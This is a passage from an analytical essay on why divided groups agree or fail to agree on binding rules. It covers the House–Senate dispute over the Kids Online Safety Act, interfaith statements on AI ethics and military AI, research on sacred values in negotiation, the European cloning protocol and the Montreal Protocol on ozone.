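House Republicans rewrote KOSA at least three times in two years, according to The Washington Times (2026). Their November 2025 draft dropped the duty of care and barred states from passing or enforcing related laws. In March 2026 a House committee approved a version on a party-line vote, as part of a larger package called the KIDS Act. The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, then made a deal with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. The new text allowed stricter state laws and added privacy protections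 for minors, but still had no duty of care.

The House passed its child online safety bill on June 29 under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The bill got 267 of 384 votes, eleven more than it needed. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, which includes a duty of care, by voice vote. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version (Casper, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, 2026).

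### What a duty of care would add

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians. Under the Senate bill, platforms would have to take "reasonable care" when they build and run their design features, so as to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Design features include endless scrolling, notifications and personalized recommendations.

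If a 14-year-old develops an eating disorder after an app keeps recommending videos about extreme dieting, the Senate bill would let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ask whether a reasonably careful company would have built its recommendation system that way. The House bill would require companies to have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, which does not include eating disorders.

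The two tests also differ for harms on both lists, such as sexual exploitation. The House test would require a company to have sensible policies and follow them, while the Senate test would require it to take care in designing the product. A court would have to decide what is "reasonable" under either test, so the gap may be narrower than the senators suggest. But a company with good policies and a dangerous product would have a stronger legal defense under the House text.

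The table compares the House bill as passed with the Senate bill as the committee amended it.

| Question | House bill | Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care | None. Reasonable policies against violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, alcohol, tobacco, gambling and financial deception | Reasonable care in design, against the same harms plus eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use and some depression and anxiety |
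| State laws | Displaces only state laws that conflict with it, and keeps stricter laws and state injury suits | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| Enforcement | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Age checks | Not required of social media, but required of pornography sites | Not required |
| When a platform counts as knowing that a user is a minor | It knew or should have known | It knew, or the circumstances fairly implied it |

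The chambers were much further apart a year ago. Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, told The Record that the dispute over state laws "got resolved". House lawmakers also dropped their demand that a platform be liable only if it actually knew a child's age. Golin said the old standard had let companies collect data on children under 13 who claimed to be older.

### Would the House bill weaken state lawsuits?

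Not everyone agreed that the June deal had settled pre-emption. Under the House text, the section on harms does not "impose a duty of care". In March, the trial lawyers' group AAJ (2026) had argued that such wording could destroy state negligence cases, because negligence requires a duty. Days before the House vote, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the bill would let companies escape cases like those they had recently lost in California and New Mexico, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

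Pallone answered on the House floor that the bill was "a floor, not a ceiling", meant to let states pass their own duties of care and let existing lawsuits continue. The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), mostly supports him. The disputed sentence only limits how courts may read one part of the federal law, and a separate clause protects state injury law and any state rule that gives minors more protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) also describes the bill as a federal floor. Cantwell's worry still has some basis, because a company's lawyers would probably cite the sentence in court, but it applied much more strongly to the March text.

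A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general backed the Senate version in February, according to Biometric Update. In a later letter, published by the Hawaii Attorney General (2026), attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, objecting that it would displace state laws and let the federal government intervene in states' cases. The June deal largely met the first objection. But the House bill still bars a state from suing a company under the act while the federal government is suing it for the same violation. A state that thought the FTC's case was weak would have to wait or sue under its own law.

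### Do the bills require age checks?

Both bills say they don't require platforms to verify ages. But both make a platform's obligations depend on what it knows about a user's age, and a platform that guesses wrong could be sued. Joe Mullin of the EFF expects most services to respond by collecting more information, such as driver's licenses or face scans. The Congressional Research Service notes that some platforms might instead change their service for all users. That would protect privacy better, but companies that earn more when users stay longer have little reason to do it.

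### One clause, two opposite fears

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, told the Senate in July 2024 that the duty of care would open a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences". He worried that platforms would have to suppress discussion of subjects such as climate change and abortion, because almost any subject can make a teenager anxious. The speech appears under the title *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024*, the unrelated bill the Senate used to carry KOSA.

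On the left, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts feared how a Republican president's appointees would use the same clause. After the August committee vote, Senator Markey's office (2026) warned that the bill could be "weaponized" against LGBTQ young people, especially under the Trump administration's FTC. Critics told The Record that, as a precaution, platforms might remove educational material about being gay or even about healthy eating.

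Both fears arise because somebody has to decide what the bill means by reasonable care. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed KOSA for five years without taking a side, pointed out that the answer can change with each administration. Members of either party can therefore oppose the clause because of what officials from the other party might do with it.

The sponsors changed the bill to answer these objections. The 2024 text listed anxiety and depression among the harms, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The 2026 text covers these disorders only if they have objectively verifiable, clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use, which largely answers Paul's example about climate change. Another revision barred the FTC and the states from suing over content or speech. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the changes won over X and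 Apple. Some LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition after an earlier revision, according to CT Mirror (2026).

The remaining critics doubt that design and content can be separated. Blumenthal calls the bill "content neutral". Limits on late-night notifications fit that description, but the harm a recommendation system does depends on whether it shows cooking videos or starvation diets. Even with a ban on lawsuits over speech, a nervous company could still delete any content that might lead to a lawsuit over design. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said the bill would let the government "create incentives for censorship". Her organization would prefer that Congress limit the data companies may collect.

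Courts have given House leaders some reason for caution. Judges have struck down social media laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia, partly because the laws exempted some kinds of sites and so seemed to favor some speech over other speech, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026). Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican who sponsored the House version of KOSA, said that "a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child". But those rulings were about which sites a law covers, and removing the duty of care does not solve that problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions in both bills could face the same challenge. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, opposed the House bill too.

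Parents who have campaigned for KOSA want its duty of care because it could make companies change their products before anyone is hurt, and critics fear it for the same reason. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son David killed himself after online bullying, has traveled from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to lobby for the bill. She was in the House gallery when members debated the KIDS Act, and she still wants the stronger version. But fifteen children's and medical groups endorsed the weaker House package.

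### How two majorities can block each other

The 267 votes for the KIDS Act don't show that a majority of the House opposes a duty of care. Under the fast-track procedure, members could not amend the bill, so they could only pass it as written or reject it, like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Representative Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician, urged a yes vote and called for a duty of care in the same speech. Kathy Castor of Florida also supported the bill and hoped the Senate would pass "a very strong" one. A majority of the House might vote for the Senate's text, but nobody knows because Johnson has not put it to a vote.

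In the Senate, the obstacle is floor time. KOSA has about 75 co-sponsors, well over the 60 votes needed to end debate. But formally ending debate takes days, and the majority leader, John Thune, decides which bills get that time. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who opposes the duty of care, thought Thune might avoid a vote for that reason. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that in June Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin tried another route, offering their own child-safety proposals as amendments to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass.

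Even if the Senate passed KOSA again, the two chambers would still have to agree on a single text. The split is mainly between House and Senate Republicans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026), so party discipline does not help. The chambers must also decide whether a package should override some state laws on artificial intelligence.

The Senate sponsors have reasons to refuse the House bill even if they think it would do some good. Congress last passed a major law on children's safety online in 1998, so the sponsors can expect any new law to last a long time. Suppose they value their own bill at 10, the House bill at 4 and no new law at 0. With only one chance, they should hold out if they see more than a 40 percent chance of passing their own. If they also believe the House bill would damage state lawsuits worth 2 to them, its value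 falls to 2 and the threshold to 20 percent. This is why the argument over pre-emption mattered so much, and settling it should make a deal easier.

The calculation leaves out what happens to children while the senators wait. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the House she refused to ask families to wait for "a perfect bill that may never come". Her argument is strong, but having no federal law is less bad for the sponsors than it was in 2022, because states have passed their own laws and juries have found against the companies. A Utah legislator whose own law is on hold in court told Roll Call that platforms are adding protections for children under this pressure. The sponsors also fear that a weak law would make it look as if Congress had dealt with the problem, a worry like the one about implied permission in the cloning talks.

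House leaders lose little by refusing, because they can tell voters that they passed a bill and the Senate rejected it. Ruane thought in August that an election favoring the Democrats might change that calculation in the weeks before the new Congress begins in January. But the current members and leaders will still be in office during those weeks, and any bill they leave unfinished will have to start again in the next Congress.

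### How much did lobbying matter?

Blumenthal blames the industry, and warned in June that the White House might form an "alliance with Big Tech". Google and Meta still opposed the Senate bill after the changes that satisfied X and Apple. Before the August vote, a trade group that represents Google, Meta and Amazon wrote to the Commerce Committee to oppose KOSA, arguing that parents should guide their children's online habits with the tools they already have. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met with someone in Thune's office in March, and a Roll Call photographer took his picture as he left. Nothing published shows what they discussed.

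The industry does prefer the House text. NetChoice, another trade group, called the amended House bill "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's, though it thought both unconstitutional. Lobbying is also most effective when few people decide. A company can stop a bill with 75 co-sponsors if it persuades one leader not to schedule a vote, and without a vote there is no roll call showing who opposed the bill.

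However, lobbying does not explain the June deal well. House Republicans gave up the ban on stricter state laws and accepted a tougher standard for knowing a user's age, and companies had good reason to dislike both changes. According to The Record, bereaved parents were pivotal in those talks. Johnson's objection to the duty of care also matches what civil liberties groups have argued for years, and some of those groups oppose the House bill that the industry finds easier to accept. Companies probably helped keep the duty of care off the House floor, but some of their allies there would have opposed it anyway.

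## Why do religious groups find joint statements on AI easier than joint rules?

Unlike Congress, a church writes rules for people who have promised to obey them, and some churches have strict rules about technology. Since 2020, leaders of many religions have also signed joint statements on artificial intelligence, but these require very little of the religious signers.

### Churches that divided over the telephone

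The Old Order Amish and Old Order Mennonites of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, travel by horse and buggy and keep apart from the wider world. Diane Zimmerman Umble's *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003) explains how their rules work. People who join a church promise to follow its *Ordnung*, or code of conduct, for life, and the congregation can excommunicate and shun anyone who breaks that promise. When a new question comes up, leaders and members discuss it and add the answer to the code as they reach consensus.

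Telephones became such a question in the 1900s, when ten companies competed for customers in the county. Farmers wanted market prices and a way to call for help. At least one Old Order Mennonite sat on a telephone company's board. Opponents circulated a tract that called the telephone "a sinful network". Umble argues that the telephone threatened to draw conversation away from the home and toward outsiders.

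One Mennonite district compromised over the telephone. In August 1905 its bishop, Jonas Martin, told members not to own telephone company stock but let them keep their phones. Two years later the district's oldest and most conservative deacon begged him to avoid a split. Martin's next ruling banned phones only for clergy, according to Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*. Mennonite leaders elsewhere decided for themselves. Those in Ontario limited phones to businesses, while the Ohio and Indiana groups suffered a major division.

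The Amish banned the telephone from their homes by 1909, according to Woodslane's *Holding the Line*, a summary of Umble's book. One Old Order man wrote that the ban began after two women gossiped by phone about a third, who was listening on the shared line. The dispute reached the church, and the ministers decided that members had better not have phones. Some families refused to give them up, and in 1910 about a fifth of the members left.

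The telephone's part in that split is uncertain because the Old Order Amish keep few written records. The man who told the story thought the telephone was one of several issues. The people who left, later known as the Beachy Amish, said they objected mainly to shunning. Each side remembers the split in a way that suits its own case. The Old Order Amish see the Beachys as a warning about worldliness, while the Beachys would rather have left over mercy than over a telephone. Umble concludes that the telephone helped mark disagreements about excommunication and community but did not create them alone. The Beachys later accepted tractors, electricity and cars, which also suggests a wider disagreement about how far to keep apart from the world.

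The Amish shared a faith, a dialect and a style of dress, yet they could not all accept one rule about phones. Those who did not accept it left, so the church could still bind those who stayed. An interfaith body cannot enforce a joint rule this way, because its members have made no vow to it and it cannot shun them.

### Rules that show who belongs

Ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities share a fear of the internet but set different rules for it. In May 2012, more than 40,000 ultra-Orthodox men filled Citi Field, a New York stadium, to hear rabbis warn about the internet's dangers. Some Hasidic groups, which follow hereditary rabbis, forbid the internet at home and allow it only for work, through a filter. Other communities let members carry filtered smartphones. Some filters open only approved sites, while others block known bad ones. In Israel, a rabbinical committee certifies "kosher" phones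 that make calls but cannot browse the web. Chabad-Lubavitch, a Hasidic movement that seeks out less observant Jews, runs a large website to reach them. Schools do much of the enforcement, and many refuse to admit children whose parents keep an unfiltered device at home.

A minimum standard for filters is hard to agree on, even though all these groups want to keep out pornography, because a phone rule also marks membership. Neighbors can tell something about a family from its phone, as they can from a buggy or a hat. A strict community that adopted a looser group's rule would look lax to its own members, and a looser one that adopted a stricter rule would seem to admit that its rabbis had been wrong.

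A common rule would also add little, because each community can already protect its own members. Suppose a community values its own phone rule at 10, with 6 for protecting families and 4 for showing who belongs. A compromise shared with its neighbors might protect families almost as well, at 5, but would no longer show who belongs. The community would value the compromise at only 5, so it keeps its own rule. If the groups fail to agree, each still has the separate rule it prefers.

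AI weapons are different because a church cannot protect anyone from them by changing its members' habits, so a rule of its own would have almost no effect. Only governments and companies can act, and religious groups can sign an appeal to them without giving up much, whatever their other differences.

### Who signed, and what they promised

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian innovation ministry and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Signers commit to six principles, which Rome Call's *The call* lists as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) reports that Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, joined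 at a ceremony in the Vatican in January 2023. The Church of England also signed. In July 2024, Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders were among those who met to sign in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park.

That event brought together eleven religions and sixteen new signatories, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The press office reasoned that the Rome Call represents most of the world's people because 85 percent of people identify with a religious tradition and leaders of every major religion had signed. That overstates the Rome Call's reach, since the leaders signed for themselves or their institutions and their signatures don't require believers to do anything.

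Rome Call's *Join Us* asks organizations that endorse the Rome Call to make concrete commitments, promote the principles, report on what they have done and publicize the text. It mentions no audit of the reports and no penalty for an organization that stops following the principles. Fortune (2020) predicted at the launch that critics might find the Rome Call vague and hard to enforce, and Tech Monitor (2024) later called it symbolic. Its accountability principle is that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does, but the text does not specify who. The principles also mostly concern how people design AI systems, so they require almost nothing of rabbis or monks, few of whom design any. They could in theory constrain Microsoft, but nobody checks whether the company follows them.

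The Rome Declaration of July 2026 has more substance, though it is only partly a religious text. Participants in an assembly of about 200 people hosted by the Vatican signed it at Rome's city hall on July 16. They included 30 Nobel laureates, around 20 leading AI researchers and several former heads of state, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). Religious leaders from several faiths and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part, Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The physicist Brian Schmidt, one of the laureates, thought only the Vatican could have gathered such a group, and said he might reach a million people while the pope could reach two billion.

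The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It says no organization should start, and no government should allow, fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without a way to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. It also asks governments and companies to set up shared means of verification so that a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI is possible.

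The clause on self-improvement comes closest to a rule because it specifies an act and the people who must not commit it. But it names no one to judge whether a company's means of halting a system are good enough, and it states no consequence for a company that goes ahead anyway. The signers set no deadline for the treaty, and the AI company employees who took part did not commit their employers. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, called the text "a useful starting point" whose value depends on governments turning it into rules.

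The World Council of Churches signed a narrower and angrier statement a month earlier. The council says it has 356 member churches with more than 580 million Christians (World Council of Churches, 2026). The Roman Catholic Church cooperates with it but is not a member. The council and 225 other signers, mostly advocacy groups and experts, published the text as a UN meeting on military AI opened in Geneva (Palombaro, *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare*, 2026). The United States did not attend the meeting (Arms Control Today, 2026).

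Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies to refuse contracts with armies that may be breaking international law. It also calls on states to disclose how they already use AI in war and to stop using it, including large language models, to select targets. These demands are all on companies and states, so a church that signed would not have to sell its shares in a company that supplies targeting software, or advise its members against working there. Bishop Martin asked more of his Mennonites in 1905, when he told them not to own telephone stock. The council could not have imposed such a duty anyway, because its constitution does not allow it to legislate for its member churches.

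### The same words with different meanings

Like religious leaders, other groups have tended to agree on broad principles for AI. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, then at ETH Zurich, covered 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other organizations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, and avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each. Human dignity, which is central to the religious texts, appeared in only 13. The guidelines differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. The review is dated, since governments have now passed binding AI laws, but it describes the Rome Call well.

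Religious groups can all call for "human control" without agreeing on what rules it requires. Evangelical and Jewish leaders who met in Rome in October 2025 wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The Rome Declaration's signers want "meaningful human control" of nuclear weapons. The World Council and its co-signers also value meaningful human control, but they argue that it is impossible with current AI targeting systems, because a person who must approve targets at great speed ends up approving them without real review.

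A group could sign all three texts without contradicting itself, since they concern different systems. A treaty would have to settle the question the texts leave open. Its drafters would have to decide whether an officer who spends a few seconds on each target that an AI system proposes is in control. The co-signers of the warfare statement would say no, but many armies would disagree.

The warfare statement also contains a version of the argument about implied permission. Its signers reject promises to keep a "human in the loop" because, they say, such promises help make AI in military decisions seem normal. By the same reasoning, a treaty against "reckless" use of AI in nuclear systems might seem to approve careful use. The Holy See raised this kind of objection to a narrow cloning ban but helped launch the Rome Call, whose principles do not mention weapons. The two positions are compatible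 because a list of general virtues does not sort acts into forbidden and permitted, so readers have little reason to infer that whatever it omits is allowed.

More specific demands would also put off some of the Rome Call's supporters. Microsoft has belonged to the Rome Call since 2020, but the signers of the warfare statement object to its work for the US Department of Defense. They also call Israel's attacks on Gaza genocidal, and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, which helped organize the Hiroshima ceremony, could hardly have signed a statement that said so. The signers of the Rome Call share general reasons but leave the outcomes open, which is the reverse of what Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*, where people agree on an outcome for different reasons.

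### When an offer of money backfires

Negotiators who face a stubborn opponent usually improve their offer. Members of standards committees do this with technical compromises and cheap patent licenses. Better offers may fail when one side considers the issue sacred, meaning that no benefit could justify giving way.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed compromise on the issue at stake, but only some ruled it out whatever the benefit to their people. This group, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

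Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. Two of the sets were:

| Version | Deal shown to settlers | Deal shown to Palestinian students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Two states. Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Two states. Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel |
| With money added | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years |
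| With a symbolic concession added | Palestinians also give up any claim to a right of return | Israel also recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for wrongs done to them |

Adding money made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. In other versions, the researchers offered a life free of war instead of money, with the same result. But a better offer softened opposition among people who did not treat the issue as sacred.

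Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' outrage without making participants more confident that the deal would work. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. If half of them had felt that way about the plain deal, about a third would have with the concession. There was clear evidence that concessions lowered support for violence among refugees and weaker evidence among settlers. The researchers reported no such effect among students. These results show that opposition became less intense, but not that absolutists would have accepted the deal.

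Later tests come mostly from the same researchers. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that Ginges and Atran found a similar effect among Indonesian students at Islamic schools, who became less willing to compromise over religious law when offered a material benefit. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. About 14 percent of those asked about nuclear energy thought Iran should never give up its program, however great the benefits. Both an offer of $40 billion and a threat of sanctions made this group like a deal less. Neither affected the other participants, so this time a better offer did not soften ordinary opponents.

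Dehghani and colleagues found no backfire when they asked about nuclear weapons, and suggested that Iranians attach national and religious meaning mainly to nuclear energy. That may be right, but only 75 of the people asked about weapons held the issue sacred. They were split among three versions of the deal, with about 25 people in each, too few to detect a modest effect. The difference between the energy and weapons results was not statistically reliable. The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, unlike Iranians in general.

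The main objection to this research is that people may call a value sacred and still trade it when the stakes are high enough. Psychologists who had studied American students called such values "pseudo-sacred" because the students would give them up to, for example, save many lives. Atran (2025) replies in *What Sustains Wars* that fighters in real wars have died, and sacrificed friends and family, for values of this kind. This is good evidence that some people mean what they say, but weaker evidence about negotiations, because the people who sign agreements are usually not the ones most willing to die.

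None of the participants in these surveys had to live with the deal they read about. Interviews with political leaders help a little. In 2006, Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad told the researchers that Israel should first apologize for 1948, "and then we can talk" about negotiating the refugees' right to return, but he was talking to academics, not to Israel.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on religious groups and AI. If the results carry over, a company that offered a church money for its poor in exchange for accepting a looser rule on weapons could make the church more hostile. Acknowledging that a machine cannot bear the guilt of killing might do more to win the church's agreement. But in the experiments, the concession usually involved something that the side making it also held sacred. A company that adds a respectful sentence to a contract gives up nothing comparable, and a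 church might notice. The same doubt applies to the clause in the cloning example, where the bloc that favored research could promise that the treaty did not approve of it while giving up almost nothing.

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, later looked for agreements that both Israelis and Palestinians might accept. In the spring of 2022 they had 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians rank hypothetical agreements made up of eight yes-or-no components, such as a freeze on settlements or free access to holy sites. From these rankings they calculated how each public would rate all 256 possible combinations. On average, both publics preferred 55 of the combinations to the status quo, and the most popular included practical improvements to daily life. They did not test whether money would help or hurt. They also assumed that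 people would trade one component for another and averaged the answers within each public, so a large minority could refuse any trade even if the public appears, on average, ready to make one.

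## When have divided groups agreed on a binding rule?

Groups that disagree about a technology sometimes sign the same binding rule. European countries signed one against human cloning in January 1998, more than three years before the UN talks began. A decade earlier, governments that had quarreled for years over ozone-damaging chemicals signed a treaty on them, which almost every state has since joined.

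### A cloning ban that leaves one word open

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, now has 46 member states. It opened its cloning protocol for signature less than a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Jeremy Laurance reported in The Independent that nineteen countries signed on the first day. The protocol took effect in March 2001, after five ratifications.

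Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings* (1998) bans "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead. Two people count as identical if they share the same genes in the cell nucleus, so the small amount of DNA that a clone gets from the egg does not exempt it from the ban. No party may suspend the ban for reasons such as public health, but any party may leave the protocol with about three months' notice.

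The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) gives the reasons for banning human cloning. Cloning a person lets someone else fix that person's genetic makeup in advance, and it offends human dignity by treating the child as an instrument. The drafters thought everyone had an interest in keeping the mix of their genes essentially random. They accepted the cloning of ordinary cells and tissue, left the use of embryonic cells to a later protocol on embryos, and let each country's law define "human being".

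The Netherlands used this freedom when it signed in May 1998, declaring that it understood "human being" to mean only "a human being who has been born". On that reading, a laboratory may clone an embryo and destroy it without breaking the protocol, but the same experiment would break it in a country whose law recognizes a human being from conception. Article 1 therefore bans cloned babies in every state that is a party, but its effect on research cloning varies among them.

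The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) gives the position of every member state as of November 14, 2025:

| Position | Number | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratified | 24 | Including Spain, Greece, Switzerland, Norway and Türkiye |
| Signed only | 9 | Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, San Marino, Sweden, Ukraine |
| Never signed | 13 | Including Germany, the United Kingdom, Belgium, Austria and Ireland |

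The Netherlands made the only declaration on the chart for this protocol. Leaving the word open got the Dutch to sign, but both the chart and the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings*, show no ratification, so the protocol does not bind the Netherlands.

Many states stayed out partly because no state can ratify the protocol without also ratifying its parent treaty, the 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. The convention covers subjects from medical consent to organ donation, and its Article 18 prohibits creating embryos for research. In 1999 the British government told the House of Lords that it fully supported the principles of the cloning protocol but could not properly sign the convention while still consulting on it, according to the UK Parliament's record. British law allowed scientists to create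 embryos for research under license, so Article 18 would have been hard to accept. German critics, by contrast, argued that the convention gave too little protection to people who cannot consent to medical research. The parent treaty does not explain every absence, since France, Denmark and San Marino have ratified it but not the protocol.

### Why the same device was not enough at the UN

An open definition suited Europe in 1998 partly because of Article 18, under which every party to the protocol had already promised not to create embryos for research. That promise could reassure a government that feared implied permission for research cloning. In the invented scores for the cloning talks, the bloc that wanted a total ban rated a narrow ban at 10 − 12 = −2. If Article 18 cut the loss from implied permission from 12 to 3, that bloc would score +7. The bloc that wanted research to continue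 would refuse a narrow ban combined with Article 18, because it would gain 10 and lose 15. But five willing states were enough to bring the protocol into force, so Britain could stay out without stopping the others.

The UN talks had no such parent treaty, and France and Germany insisted on worldwide agreement instead of opening a treaty to any country that wanted to join.

The stakes had also risen. American researchers first isolated human embryonic stem cells in November 1998, after the Europeans had signed. By 2002, scientists and patients supported research cloning and some national laws permitted it. Governments had found it easier to leave research cloning unresolved before anyone had much to lose from the outcome.

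The UN's 2005 declaration also used an undefined term, "human life", but the Netherlands voted against it despite having signed a text that left "human being" undefined. A government can argue that an embryo is not yet a human being, but it is much harder to argue that a human embryo is not alive or not human. In 1998 the drafters had also stated that national law would define the term. Nobody said this in 2005, so each side could fear how the other would interpret "human life".

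The European experience also supports one of Costa Rica's warnings, that a second treaty would never follow the first. The Council of Europe has since added protocols on transplants, medical research and genetic testing, but none on embryos, the question its drafters put off in 1998.

The protocol also required little of the states that ratified it. Britain had not signed it, but British law already reflected its principles. No one has shown that a cloned baby has been born in any country, whether or not that country ratified. The protocol is good evidence that governments with different views of the embryo can sign the same text, but not that such a text restrains anyone who wants to do what it forbids.

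### How the ozone treaty got past its first quarrel

The ozone negotiators asked governments and companies to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), valuable chemicals that cooled refrigerators, propelled spray cans and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

The early talks were a distributional conflict in which each side proposed a rule that it already obeyed. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community preferred its own limit on the capacity of CFC factories, which left its producers room to grow. In 1985 the two sides settled for a convention that promised research and cooperation but no cuts.

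The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 avoided the choice between the two rules. It gave each industrialized country a percentage cut from its own 1986 level and let the country decide which uses to give up. The first cuts were modest, and the parties tightened them twice within five years:

| Meeting | CFC cuts for industrialized countries, from 1986 levels |
| --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20 percent from 1993, 50 percent from 1998 |
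| London, 1990 | 50 percent from 1995, 85 percent from 1997, 100 percent from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 percent from 1994, 100 percent from 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals delay their cuts by ten years, and gave them until 2010 to stop using CFCs. A voting rule made the treaty quick to revise. If the parties cannot reach consensus on a faster schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can adopt one, subject to further conditions, and it binds all parties, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have generally kept deciding by consensus, but a state that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

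Two other provisions made staying outside the treaty less attractive. Article 4 banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties starting a year after the treaty took effect, and later banned exports to them. The more countries joined, the smaller the market left for the rest. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching. They set its budget at $160 million for three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

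The treaty also contained something like a threshold pledge. It could take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to cut while its main competitors carried on as before.

Several of these features worked because substitutes existed or were within reach. Spray cans could use other propellants, so the first 20 percent reduction cost little. A complete phase-out needed new refrigerants and solvents. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had shelved its research on substitutes around 1980 because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs stayed legal. The treaty created a market for substitutes, and DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Cheap substitutes also kept the fund's costs down.

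Other features depended on there being few producers. A ban on trade with outsiders hurts them only if they cannot easily buy elsewhere, and in the 1980s a small number of companies, mostly American and European, made most of the supply. For the same reason, a handful of rich states could meet the two-thirds threshold. Percentage cuts from each country's own baseline and majority votes on the schedule did not require a small number of producers, so negotiators on other subjects could copy them more easily.

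Compliance was also fairly easy to check. In 2018, scientists sampling the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the rise without inspecting factories, which was a large advantage over the nuclear test talks of the 1950s.

The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, according to the Wikipedia page *List of treaties by number of parties*. The same page gives 198 for the UN's 1992 climate convention, which does not commit any country to a set cut in emissions, so membership is a bad measure of success. The near-disappearance of CFC production is a better one, although with only one treaty to study, nobody can separate the effect of its fund for developing countries from that of its limits on trade with non-members. China and India joined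 soon after they were offered money, but they also faced the trade ban.

### Agreeing on the result and not the reasons

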